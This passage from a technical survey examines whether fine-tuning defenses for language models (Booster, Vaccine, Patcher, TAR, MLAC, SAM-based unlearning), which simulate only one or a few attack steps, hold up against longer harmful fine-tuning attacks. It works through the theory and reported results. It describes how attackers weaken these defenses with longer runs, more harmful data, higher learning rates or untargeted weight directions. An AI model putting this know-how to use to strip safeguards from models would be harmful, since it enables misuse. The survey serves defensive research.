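The delay is even shorter for an optimizer that rescales its steps. Adam, on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so a small but steady gradient produces a step of nearly full size. If every step moved the weight by 0.1, $B$ would overtake $A$ at the tenth step. A flat loss still limits how much the harmful loss falls per unit of distance, but it no longer keeps the weights from moving far.

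The example shows that a one-step test can rank two models wrongly, but not that it usually does. The formula for $B$ can't hold past about $x = 2.2$, where it becomes negative, because a prediction loss cannot be negative. A third loss, $5 - 0.01x$, has the same initial slope as $B$ and would fall by only 0.0003 in 33 steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether a one-step defense produces a loss more like $B$ or more like this third one.

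### When one step would be enough

One step is enough if the gradient barely changes along the attacker's path, since every later step then does about as much as the simulated one. To make this more exact, let $s$ be the length of the harmful gradient at release, and suppose the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance. Then an attack that ends at distance $r$ from the released weights satisfies

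$$h(w_0) - h(w_T) \le s\,r + \tfrac{1}{2} M r^2$$

A one-step defense mainly lowers $s$. The curvature part, $\tfrac{1}{2}Mr^2$, overtakes the slope part at $r = 2s/M$, which for $B$, with $s = 0.01$ and $M = 2$, is a distance of 0.01. Lowering $s$ while leaving $M$ unchanged therefore shrinks the distance over which the slope part is larger. Because the simulated step has some length, it also reflects a little curvature (most of the 0.011 in the table comes from the $x^2$ term), but only along one direction and only out to 0.1.

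Curvature also changes where the attacker goes. If $g$ is the attacker's gradient at release and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss there, then $T$ small steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ move the weights by approximately

$$w_T - w_0 \approx -T\eta\, g + \frac{T(T-1)}{2}\,\eta^2 H g$$

The term with $H$ describes how the path bends. It is zero for $T = 1$, so no single step can reveal it. For $T = 2{,}000$, its coefficient is almost two million times $\eta^2$.

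Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, build a theory of safety loss on this bending term. They want to explain why fine-tuning on harmless data, such as math problems, often weakens refusals. Their explanation has three conditions:

- The model's safe behavior depends mostly on a few directions in weight space, and small movements along those directions do a lot of damage.
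- At the start, the fine-tuning gradient is nearly perpendicular to those sensitive directions, so a first-order check finds nothing wrong.
- The bending term $Hg$ has a substantial component along the sensitive directions.

Under these conditions, movement along the sensitive directions grows with the square of training time. Alignment loss grows with the square of that movement, so Springer and colleagues conclude that early in training it grows at least with the fourth power of training time. At that rate, doubling the length of a short run would multiply the alignment loss by 16.

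The theory is about fine-tuning in general and does not analyze any one-step defense. Springer and colleagues distinguish attacks whose gradient already points along the sensitive directions, which do damage at once, from attacks whose gradient only turns toward those directions later. A defense that removes the immediate damage may just turn the first type of attack into the second.

The fourth-power law is less certain than the expansion behind it. The lower bound on damage has an error term that grows with the cube of the distance the weights move, and so roughly with the cube of time early in training. Over short times, a cubic term is larger than a fourth-power term, so the error could cancel the predicted damage unless some further condition keeps it small. For example, weights that follow a curved path through equally safe models would bend toward directions that looked sensitive at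 the start, but the model would stay just as safe.

Springer and colleagues also did not measure the bending, because estimating it for models of this size takes too much computation. They instead measured how much the completed weight change overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full-parameter fine-tuning, this overlap was larger for the datasets that did more harm, with one exception, but the pattern was unclear for LoRA. These results support the idea that a few directions matter, but leave open whether curvature steers fine-tuning into them.

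*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the geometry changes. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how sharply a model's output probabilities respond to changes in its weights. By this measure, safety training made the model flatter, and harmless fine-tuning then made it sharp again in some of the later layers. The flatness a developer measures at release can therefore change with later fine-tuning. The same study ranked harmless examples by their gradients and fine-tuned on top-ranked, bottom-ranked and random subsets. All three weakened safety to a comparable degree, which is hard to explain if the gradient at the start decides the outcome.

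### How long the simulated step is

The quadratic bound depends on distance, so it matters how Booster's step of length 0.1 compares with the distance a real attack covers. Huang and colleagues fine-tune with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. An Adam step moves each weight by at most about the learning rate, so with 10 million trainable weights its length is at most about

$$10^{-5} \times \sqrt{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.03$$

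Booster's simulated step is therefore about as long as three real ones. If all 2,000 steps of the real attack pointed the same way, they would move the weights a distance of about 63, or roughly 630 times the simulated step. If their directions were unrelated, as in a random walk, the distance would be about 1.4, or 14 times the simulated step. A real attack probably falls between these values.

This comparison is rough, and several assumptions go into it:

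- Ten million is a round number. Rank-32 LoRA corrections to two square matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers would have about 17 million weights, which makes a step about 0.04 long.
- The learning rate stays constant, and each weight moves by the full amount at every step. Noisy gradients make the movement smaller, while a sudden jump in the gradient can briefly make it larger.
- Distance means distance in the LoRA matrices. The model's behavior depends on their product, so equal distances at different points can have different effects.
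- All the movement counts, although in the default attack 90% of the data are harmless and much of the movement may have little to do with harmful answers.

Steps of the same length can also lower the loss by different amounts. Booster moves straight down the gradient, which lowers the loss the most for a given short distance. Adam spreads its movement more evenly over the weights. If the entries of the gradient followed a normal distribution, a full-size Adam step would lower the loss about 80% as much as a gradient step of the same length, and less if a few large entries dominated.

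These corrections are unlikely to close a gap of 14 to 630 times. Given them, though, the usual phrase "one step" seems to slightly understate what Booster simulates, which is about the first three steps of its own test attack. The gap also matters more than its size implies, because the curvature part of the bound grows with the square of distance. Increasing the distance from 0.1 to 1.4 multiplies that part by about 200, and increasing it from 0.1 to 63 multiplies that part by about 400,000.

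Taking a longer step doesn't solve the problem, because a long straight step ends somewhere that a bending path would not go. Huang and colleagues found that Booster stopped working when they made the step much longer. To cover more distance realistically, a defender has to recompute the gradient along the way, which means simulating several steps.

### An error bound for longer simulations

The most explicit theoretical argument about replacing many steps with one comes from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, which introduces Patcher. Its Proposition 1 concerns how far the gradient used in safety training is from the defender's ideal gradient.

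Let $L_-$ be the harmful loss on the attacker's data and $L_+$ the alignment loss. Starting from weights $\theta$, the attacker runs $t$ steps of gradient descent on $L_-$ with learning rate $\eta$ and reaches $z_t(\theta)$. The real attack has $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. The defender would like to lower $L_+(z_{T_{\text{test}}}(\theta))$, the loss on safe answers after the whole attack, and the ideal gradient $g^*$ says how that loss depends on the starting weights. The defender instead simulates $T_{\text{train}}$ steps and uses $\hat g$, the gradient of $L_+$ at the simulated end point, ignoring how that end point depends on the start. The relative error is

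$$\sigma = \frac{\|\hat g - g^*\|}{\|g^*\|}$$

When $\sigma$ is below 1, a small enough update along $-\hat g$ is sure to lower the loss the defender cares about. The proposition states that, for $T_{\text{train}} \le T_{\text{test}}$,

$$\sigma \le \eta \big( M_- T_{\text{test}} + M_+ G\,(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}) \big) + O(\eta^2)$$

The constants $M_-$ and $M_+$ limit how much the gradients of $L_-$ and $L_+$ can change per unit of distance. At every point of the attack from step $T_{\text{train}}$ to step $T_{\text{test}}$, the attacker's gradient (of $L_-$) is at most $G$ times as long as the defender's gradient (of $L_+$). $O(\eta^2)$ stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as $\eta^2$ as the learning rate $\eta$ goes to zero.

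The bound has two terms, one for each shortcut the defender takes. The first, $M_- T_{\text{test}}$, comes from ignoring how the end point of the attack depends on its start. Each attack step multiplies that dependence by a matrix close to the identity, and the small deviations from the identity accumulate over $T_{\text{test}}$ steps. The second, $M_+G(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})$, comes from measuring the gradient too early, after $T_{\text{train}}$ steps instead of $T_{\text{test}}$. A longer simulation reduces only the second term.

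With realistic numbers, the reduction is small. Patcher's default attack has 2,000 steps. Raising the simulation from 50 steps to 300 lowers $T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}}$ by 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700. Going from a single step to 300 lowers it by 15%. If $M_-$ and $M_+G$ were equal, the whole bound would fall by only 6% between 50 and 300 steps. Such a small drop only weakly explains the large improvement in Patcher's experiments over the same range.

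The bound could fall further, because the 13% figure keeps $G$ fixed, while $G$ has to cover only the part of the attack that the simulation leaves out. Right after safety training, the model fits safe answers so well that the gradient of $L_+$ is probably tiny, so a bound that starts at step 1 may need a very large $G$. By step 300, the attack may have damaged the refusals enough to make that gradient much larger. A smaller $G$ would then suffice, but the proposition does not determine how much smaller.

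Even a simulation of full length leaves the part with $M_-$. The proof gives an exact bound without the $O(\eta^2)$ approximation:

$$\sigma \le (1 - \eta M_-)^{-T_{\text{test}}} (1 - \eta M_+ G)^{-(T_{\text{test}} - T_{\text{train}})} - 1$$

If $T_{\text{train}} = T_{\text{test}}$, the factor with $G$ disappears, but the bound still exceeds 1 once $\eta M_- T_{\text{test}}$ is above about 0.7, and then it no longer guarantees that the defender's update helps. For 2,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the guarantee requires $M_-$ to be below about 35. The proposition is thus most informative for short attacks or very smooth losses, where a single simulated step would also do relatively well.

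The proof's assumptions also differ a lot from the experiments. The proof assumes the attacker uses plain gradient descent and the same data as the defender, with a learning rate small enough for the approximations to hold. In the experiments, the attacker and defender both use AdamW and have different examples. Lowering the bound does not show that the actual error falls, because the bound is only an upper limit.

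The proposition applies only indirectly to Booster, which does not train on safe answers at the attacked weights. Antibody's refusal term matches the proposition's setup with $T_{\text{train}} = 1$, except for its rescaled step and generic refusals.

Proposition 2 deals with Patcher's reuse of one simulated attack, whose weight change it adds to the model during the next $k$ defense updates. With equal horizons, $T_{\text{train}} = T_{\text{test}} = T$, the error after $k$ updates satisfies

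$$\sigma \le B_\eta + \eta^2 M_- M_+ T k + O(\eta^3)$$

where $B_\eta$ is about $\eta M_- T$ and does not depend on $k$. Because the cost of reuse contains $\eta^2$, it is small when the learning rate is small. Relative to $B_\eta$, it is about $\eta M_+ k$, which at Patcher's default settings ($\eta = 10^{-5}$ and $k = 1{,}000$) equals $0.01 M_+$. Reuse therefore adds little error as long as $M_+$ is well below 100. This is a more useful result than Proposition 1 in practice, because it gives a reason to expect that a defender can afford longer simulations.

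### Short-horizon bias

Researchers met a similar problem earlier in meta-optimization, where one optimization process tunes another. A common example is choosing a learning rate by simulating some training steps and measuring how far the loss falls. The simulation has to be much shorter than real training because the tuner repeats it thousands of times. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) showed that settings chosen this way can be very poor for long runs.

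Wu and colleagues first studied a quadratic loss with 1,000 weights and noisy gradients, steep in some directions and shallow in others. A low learning rate quickly reduces the random bouncing along steep directions, which lowers the loss one step ahead, but it makes hardly any progress along shallow ones. They compared a greedy schedule, which minimizes the expected loss after the next step, with a schedule tuned for the loss after 250 steps. The greedy schedule ended with a loss of 63.86 and the 250-step schedule with 4.25. The best fixed setting also did better than the greedy schedule, with a loss of 42.19.

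The effect also appeared in a small neural network that classified handwritten digits. Wu and colleagues tuned one learning-rate schedule for a horizon of 100 steps and another for 20,000. After 20,000 steps of training, the schedule tuned for 100 steps gave a training loss more than a thousand times as high as the other schedule did. A horizon of 100 steps was typical of work in that field, so simulating more than one step may still not be enough.

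A one-step defense creates a similar incentive. The simulated step makes most of its progress along the steepest directions of the harmful loss, so the penalty mainly rewards flattening those. A long attack can also make progress along shallow directions, where one step achieves almost nothing. A defender could therefore achieve a very low penalty while leaving many of the directions a 2,000-step attack would use unchanged.

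In the quadratic problem, short-horizon bias arises only when gradients are noisy and some directions are steeper than others. Without noise, or with equal curvature and noise in every direction, the greedy learning rate was optimal. The analogy is limited, however, because that result applies to tuning the learning rate on a fixed loss, whereas a defender changes the loss itself. The result therefore doesn't show that one-step defenses work without noise, and the one-step approximation fails in the invented example above, which has one weight and no noise. The experiments also don't show that such defenses must fail when gradients are noisy.

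Wu and colleagues point out that the bias is harmless when the real horizon is also short, as in few-shot learning, where a model adapts to a new task from a handful of examples. The meta-learning shortcut that Booster borrows suits few-shot learning much better than it suits defense against an attacker who can keep training.

### Every defense protects a limited region

Zloczower and colleagues argue more broadly, without relying on the details of any one loss, that enough training should take the model beyond what the defender prepared for. In their view, the protection from each of the four loss templates is tied to something limited: a neighborhood of the released weights, the representations the model had during safety training, the path of a simulated attack, or a trained link between harmful progress and lost ability. After release, nothing keeps the weights where these properties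 hold. In their example, the model is on a nearly flat stretch of harmful loss, so the attacker makes little progress at first and then reaches a steeper part, as in loss $B$. They present this as one possible mechanism and don't claim it is established for every defense.

The argument shows that a defender needs separate evidence of resistance to longer attacks, because the training objective gives no guarantee outside the region. It does not prove that the defense fails there. A model can still resist outside the region, just as a classifier can be right about images unlike those it trained on. The region could also be large enough to contain any attack that someone is likely to pay for. And an attacker using plain gradient descent may take a very long time to leave a region where the gradient is close to zero.

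The region is limited in direction as well as distance. *Safety Anchor* (2026) argues that defenses block particular harmful directions, while a model with billions of weights has a vast number of others. In its experiments, attacks confined to randomly chosen and nearly perpendicular sets of directions all restored harmful behavior. A simulated step follows one direction for each batch of harmful data, so covering what an attacker can do might require many more simulated steps.

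A defender might try to slow training everywhere, since a multi-step attack's total update is the sum of all its steps. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) study defenses as attempts to control how fast an attacker's training converges. They link this speed to the spectral structure of the weight matrices, roughly how strongly each matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Their method, SpecDef, changes this structure and provably slows training when the attacker does not try to work around it. But they also prove that, for a broad class of such methods including their own, an attacker who knows enough about the defense can restore fast training with only a linear increase in model size. They conclude that further progress against such attackers will require methods that do more than control convergence speed.

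## Tests by the authors of one-step defenses

Theory doesn't settle whether training against one simulated step slows an attack of thousands of steps, so this has to be tested with real attacks. The designers of the one-step defenses ran the first such tests in 2024, and the results were encouraging. Booster, for example, greatly reduced the damage from an attack of 2,000 steps. But the designers' tables also suggest that the protection weakens as attacks get larger, although most of these comparisons vary several things at once.

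### Results at the default settings

To test Vaccine, Huang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune a safety-trained Llama-2-7B model for about 4,000 steps on 1,000 examples that mixed a sentiment task with harmful answers. Their main result is a harmful score up to 9.8 points lower than the undefended model's, reached with 5% harmful data (42.8 against 52.6). With 20% harmful data, the gap was only 3.4 points (56.6 against 60.0), which could be due to chance in a test with 500 requests.

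Vaccine had much of its advantage even without harmful data. After fine-tuning on sentiment examples alone, the undefended model scored 48.6 and the Vaccine model 42.4. Making 20% of the data harmful raised the undefended model's score by 11.4 points and the Vaccine model's by 14.2, so at that share Vaccine didn't reduce the damage from the harmful examples. The Vaccine model was also not very safe before fine-tuning, when it scored 43.8.

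The Vaccine experiments also show that alignment loss can be a poor guide to what a model writes. When Huang and colleagues raised the size of the simulated shift, $\rho$, from 0.01 to 1, the alignment loss after the attack fell from 0.044 to 0.0075, but the harmful score stayed at 54.4. Larger shifts did lower the score, to 44.2 at $\rho = 10$. The direction of the shift also mattered, so a gradient step captures something about the attack that random noise does not. At $\rho = 2$, Vaccine had a harmful score of 49.0 and 93.6% accuracy on the sentiment task, while random noise strong enough to cut accuracy to 73.8% still left a harmful score of 56.0.

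Booster's results were much stronger. The default attack of Huang and colleagues was a LoRA run of 2,000 steps on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. After this attack, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 8.3 with Booster, 28.3 with Vaccine and 33.7 with no defense. All three models classified about 93% of the sentiment examples correctly, so Booster did not lower the score by making the model useless. It also worked on newer models, with scores of 11.2 against 64.3 for Gemma2-9B and 1.6 against 25.5 for Qwen2-7B.

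Huang and colleagues also tracked the Llama model during the attack. The undefended model's harmful score kept climbing over 2,000 steps, while Booster's barely rose. The undefended model's harmful loss started higher than Booster's but ended lower, because Booster's fell so slowly. This is the best evidence in the original studies that one simulated step can stand in for many.

Booster also needs a lot of ordinary safety data. In a separate experiment with 500 refusal examples instead of 5,000, its score under the default attack was 26.6. Adding Vaccine to this 500-example version lowered the score by only 3.9 points on average across five attack sizes.

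### Larger and longer attacks

Huang and colleagues varied the size of the attack by changing the number of examples the customer uploads. The harmful share stayed at 10%, and the model always trained on the data for 20 epochs, so more examples also meant more steps:

| Examples uploaded | Steps | Undefended | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
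| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 53.6 | 20.1 |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 33.6 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3 | 73.8 | 50.9 |

Booster has the lowest score in every row, but its score rises from 3.8 to 50.9. The undefended model's score levels off near 75, while Booster's is still rising quickly at 5,000 steps. By then, Vaccine has lost almost all of its advantage over the undefended model.

In the table, Booster roughly doubles the size of the attack needed to do the same damage. Its harmful score after 4,000 steps is almost the same as the undefended model's after 2,000, and its score after 5,000 steps is about what the undefended model would have at 2,600, judging by a straight line between the measured points. At the default settings, Booster also cuts the harmful score by three quarters, which sounds more impressive. When the customer's task was grade-school math instead of sentiment, the largest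 attack on Booster was only about 1.4 times the size needed to do the same damage to the undefended model, and Vaccine did about as well as Booster.

The number of harmful examples also rises fivefold in the table, from 50 to 250, so the extra steps may not be what does the damage. A second experiment helps to separate the two. Huang and colleagues kept the upload at 1,000 examples, and thus the attack at 2,000 steps, while changing the harmful share. Some of those runs contain as many harmful examples as a run in the first experiment, but with fewer steps:

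| Harmful examples | Steps | Undefended | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 13.6 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 21.9 | 4.8 |
| 150 | 2,000 | 49.3 | 14.2 |
| 150 | 3,000 | 63.9 | 20.1 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 61.7 | 25.5 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 74.0 | 33.6 |

In every pair of runs with the same number of harmful examples, the longer run does more damage. For Booster, the differences are 1.0, 5.9 and 8.1 points. Adding harmful examples seems to have a larger effect. Increasing them from 100 to 200 in a 2,000-step run raises Booster's score by 17.2 points.

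These comparisons are weak evidence at most, because the longer runs also contain more harmless examples, and the differences for Booster are not much larger than the variation between runs. Huang and colleagues report a score of 8.3 for Booster in their main results but 4.0 in another table, apparently with the same settings.

The longest attack in the Booster study used AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The model trained for 100 epochs, or about 7,000 steps, on 700 examples, 70 of them harmful. Booster scored 36.7 and the undefended model 40.7, so Booster lost nearly all of its advantage. The length of the run may not be the only reason, because the harmless data also differed. Open-ended instructions teach a model to comply with requests in general, which may weaken refusals more than labeling sentiment does.

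Vaccine also had little effect in its longest test, which used 5,000 examples built around math problems and ran for about 50,000 steps. The harmful score was 65.0, compared with 68.4 for the undefended model.

A cleaner experiment would fine-tune on the same 1,000 examples for 20, 50 and 100 epochs. The only similar result in the Booster study is the 2,000-step curve, where Booster did well.

### Why a longer simulated step makes Booster worse

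If one short step covers too little distance, the simplest remedy would be a longer one. Huang and colleagues tried several step lengths $\alpha$ for Booster, with the default attack afterward:

| Step length $\alpha$ | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| 0 (no simulated attack) | 31.8 |
| 0.01 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 (default) | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 72.4 |
| 1 | 78.0 |

They suggest that the failure at 0.5 and above may occur because training becomes unstable or because a step that long no longer resembles what a real attack does.

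Something in the training must have made the model less safe than ordinary safety training would, so poor simulation can't be the whole explanation. If the simulated attack were merely irrelevant, the defense should have no effect and the score should be near 31.8, but it is more than twice that.

Instability is more plausible, but the penalty's strength alone doesn't explain it. For short steps, the penalty's effect on training grows in proportion to both $\alpha$ and its weight $\lambda$, so raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.5 should act like raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 25. Huang and colleagues measured harmful scores of 5.2 at $\lambda = 20$ and 23.4 at $\lambda = 50$, both far below 72.4. The score reached a similar level (77.2) only at $\lambda = 100$.

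The form of the penalty suggests a more specific reason why the scores are far above the undefended model's. The penalty pushes the harmful loss down at the released weights and up at the attacked weights. These effects nearly cancel when the two points are close together, but when they are far apart, training can satisfy the penalty by making the model good at harmful answers at the released weights and bad at them at the attacked weights. This is a conjecture, because the scores in this experiment were measured after the attack. Measuring them before the attack would be the natural test.

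The failure at 0.5 is therefore weak evidence about whether defenders should simulate longer attacks. The good result at 0.01 is more informative, because that step is probably shorter than a single step of the real attack, yet the defense worked about as well as at the default length. Booster's benefit in these tests seems to come from flattening the harmful loss near the released weights rather than from simulating a realistic portion of the attack.

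Huang and colleagues found that the best values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ differ between customer tasks, but a provider has to choose one pair before seeing any of the tasks.

### Relearning tests of SAM-based unlearning

Fan and colleagues separated the length of the attack from the amount of data more cleanly. They removed hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B-beta, a model with seven billion weights, and then fine-tuned it on the same 20 examples of the removed material for one, two or three epochs. They measured recovery with four-option multiple-choice questions, on which random guessing scores about 25%. Each result is an average over five random choices of the examples.

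Besides SAM, they tried other ways of smoothing the forget loss. Weight averaging uses the mean of several sets of weights from the unlearning run, while curvature regularization penalizes how much the gradient changes over a short step. The table gives the percentage of hazardous questions answered correctly, so lower is better:

| Unlearning method | Before attack | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
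|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26 | 43 | 60 | 63 |
| With SAM | 26 | 30 | 37 | 41 |
| With weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 39 | 57 |
| With curvature regularization | 25 | 38 | 41 | 48 |

SAM's advantage grew as the attack got longer, from 13 points after one epoch to 22 after three. But these attacks are very short, since three epochs on 20 examples take at most 60 steps.

The other rows are more direct evidence on whether early damage predicts later damage. After one epoch, weight averaging looked almost as good as SAM and clearly better than curvature regularization. After three epochs, it was nine points worse than curvature regularization. A developer who chose between those two methods after one epoch would have picked the one that did worse in the longer attack. If the order can change within 60 steps, a ranking based on a single step deserves even less trust.

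Fine-tuning the SAM model for one epoch on 60 different examples raised its accuracy to 55%, compared with 41% after three epochs on 20 examples, although both attacks present 60 examples in total. The ordinary model reached 63% in both cases. An attacker with more data can therefore remove much of SAM's advantage without a longer attack.

The benefit also depended on the unlearning method. SAM helped considerably with gradient difference, which raises the loss on unwanted text while keeping it low on other text. It barely helped with RMU, which changes only three of the model's 32 layers. After three epochs, accuracy was 59% with SAM and 64% without. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the simulated shift covering only three layers when the attacker can change all of them. Applying the shift to seven layers made RMU more resistant, which supports their explanation. A simulated attack has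 to cover the weights that a real attacker can change, as well as match the attack's direction and distance.

In another test, the unwanted material was text from the Harry Potter books. Relearning raised a measure of word-for-word recall from 0 to 67.5 after ordinary unlearning and to 58.4 after unlearning with SAM (the original model scored 99.6). Unlike Booster's longer step, a simulated shift ten times as long added some resistance, lowering SAM's 58.4 to 53.0. However, the model's score for knowledge it was supposed to keep fell sharply, from 35.5 to 23.9.

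Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied image classifiers. Their main score measures how closely an unlearned model matches one retrained without the unwanted images, with 100 being roughly a match. SAM raised the average score of a standard method, which increases the loss on those images, from 81.8 to 83.5 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. SAM improved some other methods more.

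SAM raised the overall score by preserving accuracy on images the classifier was not meant to forget, rather than by improving forgetting. With SAM, the classifier still recognized 80% of the medium-difficulty images it was meant to forget, compared with 60% without it. Tang and Khanna also report that models unlearned with SAM recover less when someone retrains them on the forgotten images, though this was not their main focus. Their best method deliberately makes the loss on forgotten images sharp in a small part of the network, and they report that it also limits relearning. This complicates the idea that a flat loss is what protects a model, though results for image classifiers may not carry over to language models.

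### A 2026 hybrid with a very small test

The workshop paper *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* compares VaccineBooster, which combines Vaccine's shift and Booster's step, with each component alone. The attack trains Llama-2-7B for one epoch on 500 examples, all harmful. If the attack used the same batch size as safety training, four, it took only 125 steps.

Before the attack, all three models refused all ten test requests. Afterward, the hybrid refused two, the Vaccine version three and the Booster version five. But the hybrid had the lowest average score from OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates how harmful a text is from 0 to 1. It scored 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster alone and 0.411 for Vaccine alone. The paper describes this as a possible trade-off between safer content and firmer refusals.

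The difference between two and five refusals out of ten requests is not statistically significant. A second run of the hybrid with the same settings produced four refusals. The clearest pattern was that moderation scores fell as activation shifts grew, down to 0.221 at the largest shift, but this also comes from single runs.

The study has no undefended model for comparison, although its Booster model, which refused the most, may have had little more than ordinary safety training. In the original Booster study, even a penalty weight $\lambda$ a hundred times as large left a harmful score of 25.6.

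### Attacks that match the defense

In most of these tests, the attack resembles the one the defender prepared for. When the defender's harmful data came from the same collection as the attacker's, Booster needed only 50 harmful examples to bring its score down to 5.1. With 20 examples it scored 54.0, worse than the undefended model. That 50 examples were enough suggests that harmful examples from this collection push the weights in similar directions, which makes the attack easy to anticipate.

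The attacker's learning rate of $10^{-5}$ is also low, at one-fiftieth of the rate used in Booster's safety training. Huang and colleagues vary the amount of data, the share of it that is harmful, the task and the model, but not the attacker's learning rate. A higher rate could weaken the defense much as a longer attack does.

Booster's results are good evidence that a fine-tuning provider, who sets the learning rate, can slow the damage from small uploads of familiar harmful data. The provider would still need to limit the size of uploads, because 2,500 examples were enough to make half of the model's answers harmful. The tests do not cover an attacker who has downloaded the weights and can raise the learning rate or keep training.

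## Experiments that lengthen the simulated attack

If one simulated step covers too little of a real attack, the obvious fix is to simulate more. Three groups have each varied the number of steps within a single defense, and all found that longer simulations protect better, at least up to a point. Comparisons between different defenses are less consistent. In one, a defense that simulates 300 steps ranked first, but one that simulates 64 ranked last, below a model with no defense.

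### One step and many steps in image classification

Researchers who train image classifiers to withstand attacks faced the same choice earlier. In their case, the attacker slightly changes an image's pixels so that the classifier mislabels it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in one step by moving every pixel a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each and pulling back any pixel that moves beyond the permitted limit.

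Aleksander Madry and colleagues showed in 2017 that a classifier trained on images from the one-step attack FGSM could be very accurate on such images and still misclassify almost all images from the multi-step attack PGD, although both attacks had the same limit on how much they could change an image. Training on PGD images worked much better.

In 2020, Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter found that training on single-step FGSM attacks could give about as much protection as training on PGD, with far less computation, if each attack began from a random point near the image. But in some runs, accuracy against PGD fell to around zero within a short stretch of training, while accuracy against FGSM stayed high. They called this catastrophic overfitting. The same year, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion traced it to a loss that had become strongly curved around each image, so that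 the gradient at the image was a poor guide to the gradient a short distance away. When they added a penalty that kept nearby gradients aligned, one-step training no longer collapsed.

With SAM, by contrast, Foret and colleagues tried several ascent steps instead of one and saw little improvement in accuracy. Later multi-step versions have mostly brought small gains or none.

Researchers test a robust classifier against an attacker who searches the permitted region for bad points, including any that a one-step simulation missed. In contrast, they test a classifier trained with SAM on new images, without attacking its weights. SAM shifts the weights during training only to find a flatter region, so a more accurate worst case adds little.

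Harmful fine-tuning is closer to the first case because the attacker searches. It is also harder to defend against, since PGD has to stay within a small fixed distance of the original image, while someone fine-tuning a model can keep moving the weights. The image results are therefore a reason to worry about one-step defenses, but they don't show that a few more steps would be enough.

### MLAC: up to 16 steps on a very small model

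Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) built the earliest of these multi-step defenses, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), in *Self-Destructing Models*. They wanted to release a model that others could use for one task but could not easily fine-tune for another. In their experiment, the permitted task was identifying a person's profession from a short biography, and the blocked task was identifying the person's gender. They replaced the pronouns in the biographies with neutral ones, because otherwise even a model with random weights learned the blocked task from ten examples.

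Each MLAC update has an inner attack and an outer update:

1. Starting from the current weights $w$, the simulated attacker fine-tunes for $K$ steps on the blocked task, which gives a series of attacked weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$.
2. The defender measures the attacker's loss at each of these points and averages the results.
3. The defender updates $w$ to lower the loss on the permitted task and raise this average.

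The objective for the released weights is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{permitted}}(w) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{blocked}}(w_k)$$

The simulated attacker also improves during training by learning its own learning rate and the starting values of the layer that makes the final prediction. When a task has only two possible answers, a defender can raise the attacker's loss by making the model confidently wrong, but an attacker can then recover the correct answers by swapping the labels. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker readjust its final predictions before they measure the loss.

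After 50,000 updates, they attacked the model with up to 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, trying 50 combinations of settings. The attacked model did about as well on the blocked task as one that had started from random weights, so the attacker gained almost nothing from the released model. With no simulated steps, the method reduces to an older one that removes information from the model's current representations. That version gave no noticeable protection against fine-tuning, while sixteen simulated steps were enough for nearly full protection.

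This was encouraging because the real attack could be about 60 times as long as the simulated one. But the model, BERT-tiny, has only about four million weights. Keeping a classifier from learning one known distinction is also much easier than keeping a language model from answering any harmful request, and the attacker's biographies came from the same dataset as the defender's.

### TAR: 64 steps with a shortcut

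Tamirisa and colleagues applied the approach to Llama-3-8B, which is about two thousand times the size of BERT-tiny. Their method, TAR, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. At each update, it samples one or more simulated attacks, which differ in data and learning rate, and runs each for 64 steps. At intervals, such as every fourth step, it computes a loss that measures how much the attack has weakened the safeguard. It then sums the gradients of these losses, adds a gradient that preserves the model's general ability, and applies the result to the weights from which the attacks began.

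A 64-step attack passes through the weights that a 4-step attack would reach, then those of an 8-step attack, and so on. Measuring every 4 steps therefore lets the defender train against 16 attack lengths while running only the longest attack.

Like Booster, TAR does not account for how the attacked weights depend on the starting weights. MLAC does, by differentiating through the whole inner attack, which is feasible for four million weights. Ignoring this dependence causes little error over Booster's one short step, but the error can build up over 64 steps, so longer simulations give a less exact gradient.

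#### Protection that lasts for only a few steps

Tamirisa and colleagues also found that a multi-step simulation can fail much as a one-step defense does. They first considered MLAC's objective, which raises the attacker's cross-entropy loss on hazardous text. The model learned to make this loss very high during the first few steps of the simulated attack, but the loss was low again at later steps, so the attacker recovered well before step 64.

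This defense would have seemed excellent in a test that measured only the first step. The result is a real counterpart to the invented loss $B$, although it concerns the level of the attacker's loss, whereas Booster uses how far that loss falls in one step. One likely cause is that the objective sums the losses along the attack, so a very large early loss can make up for small later ones. This can only be part of the explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues had capped the loss.

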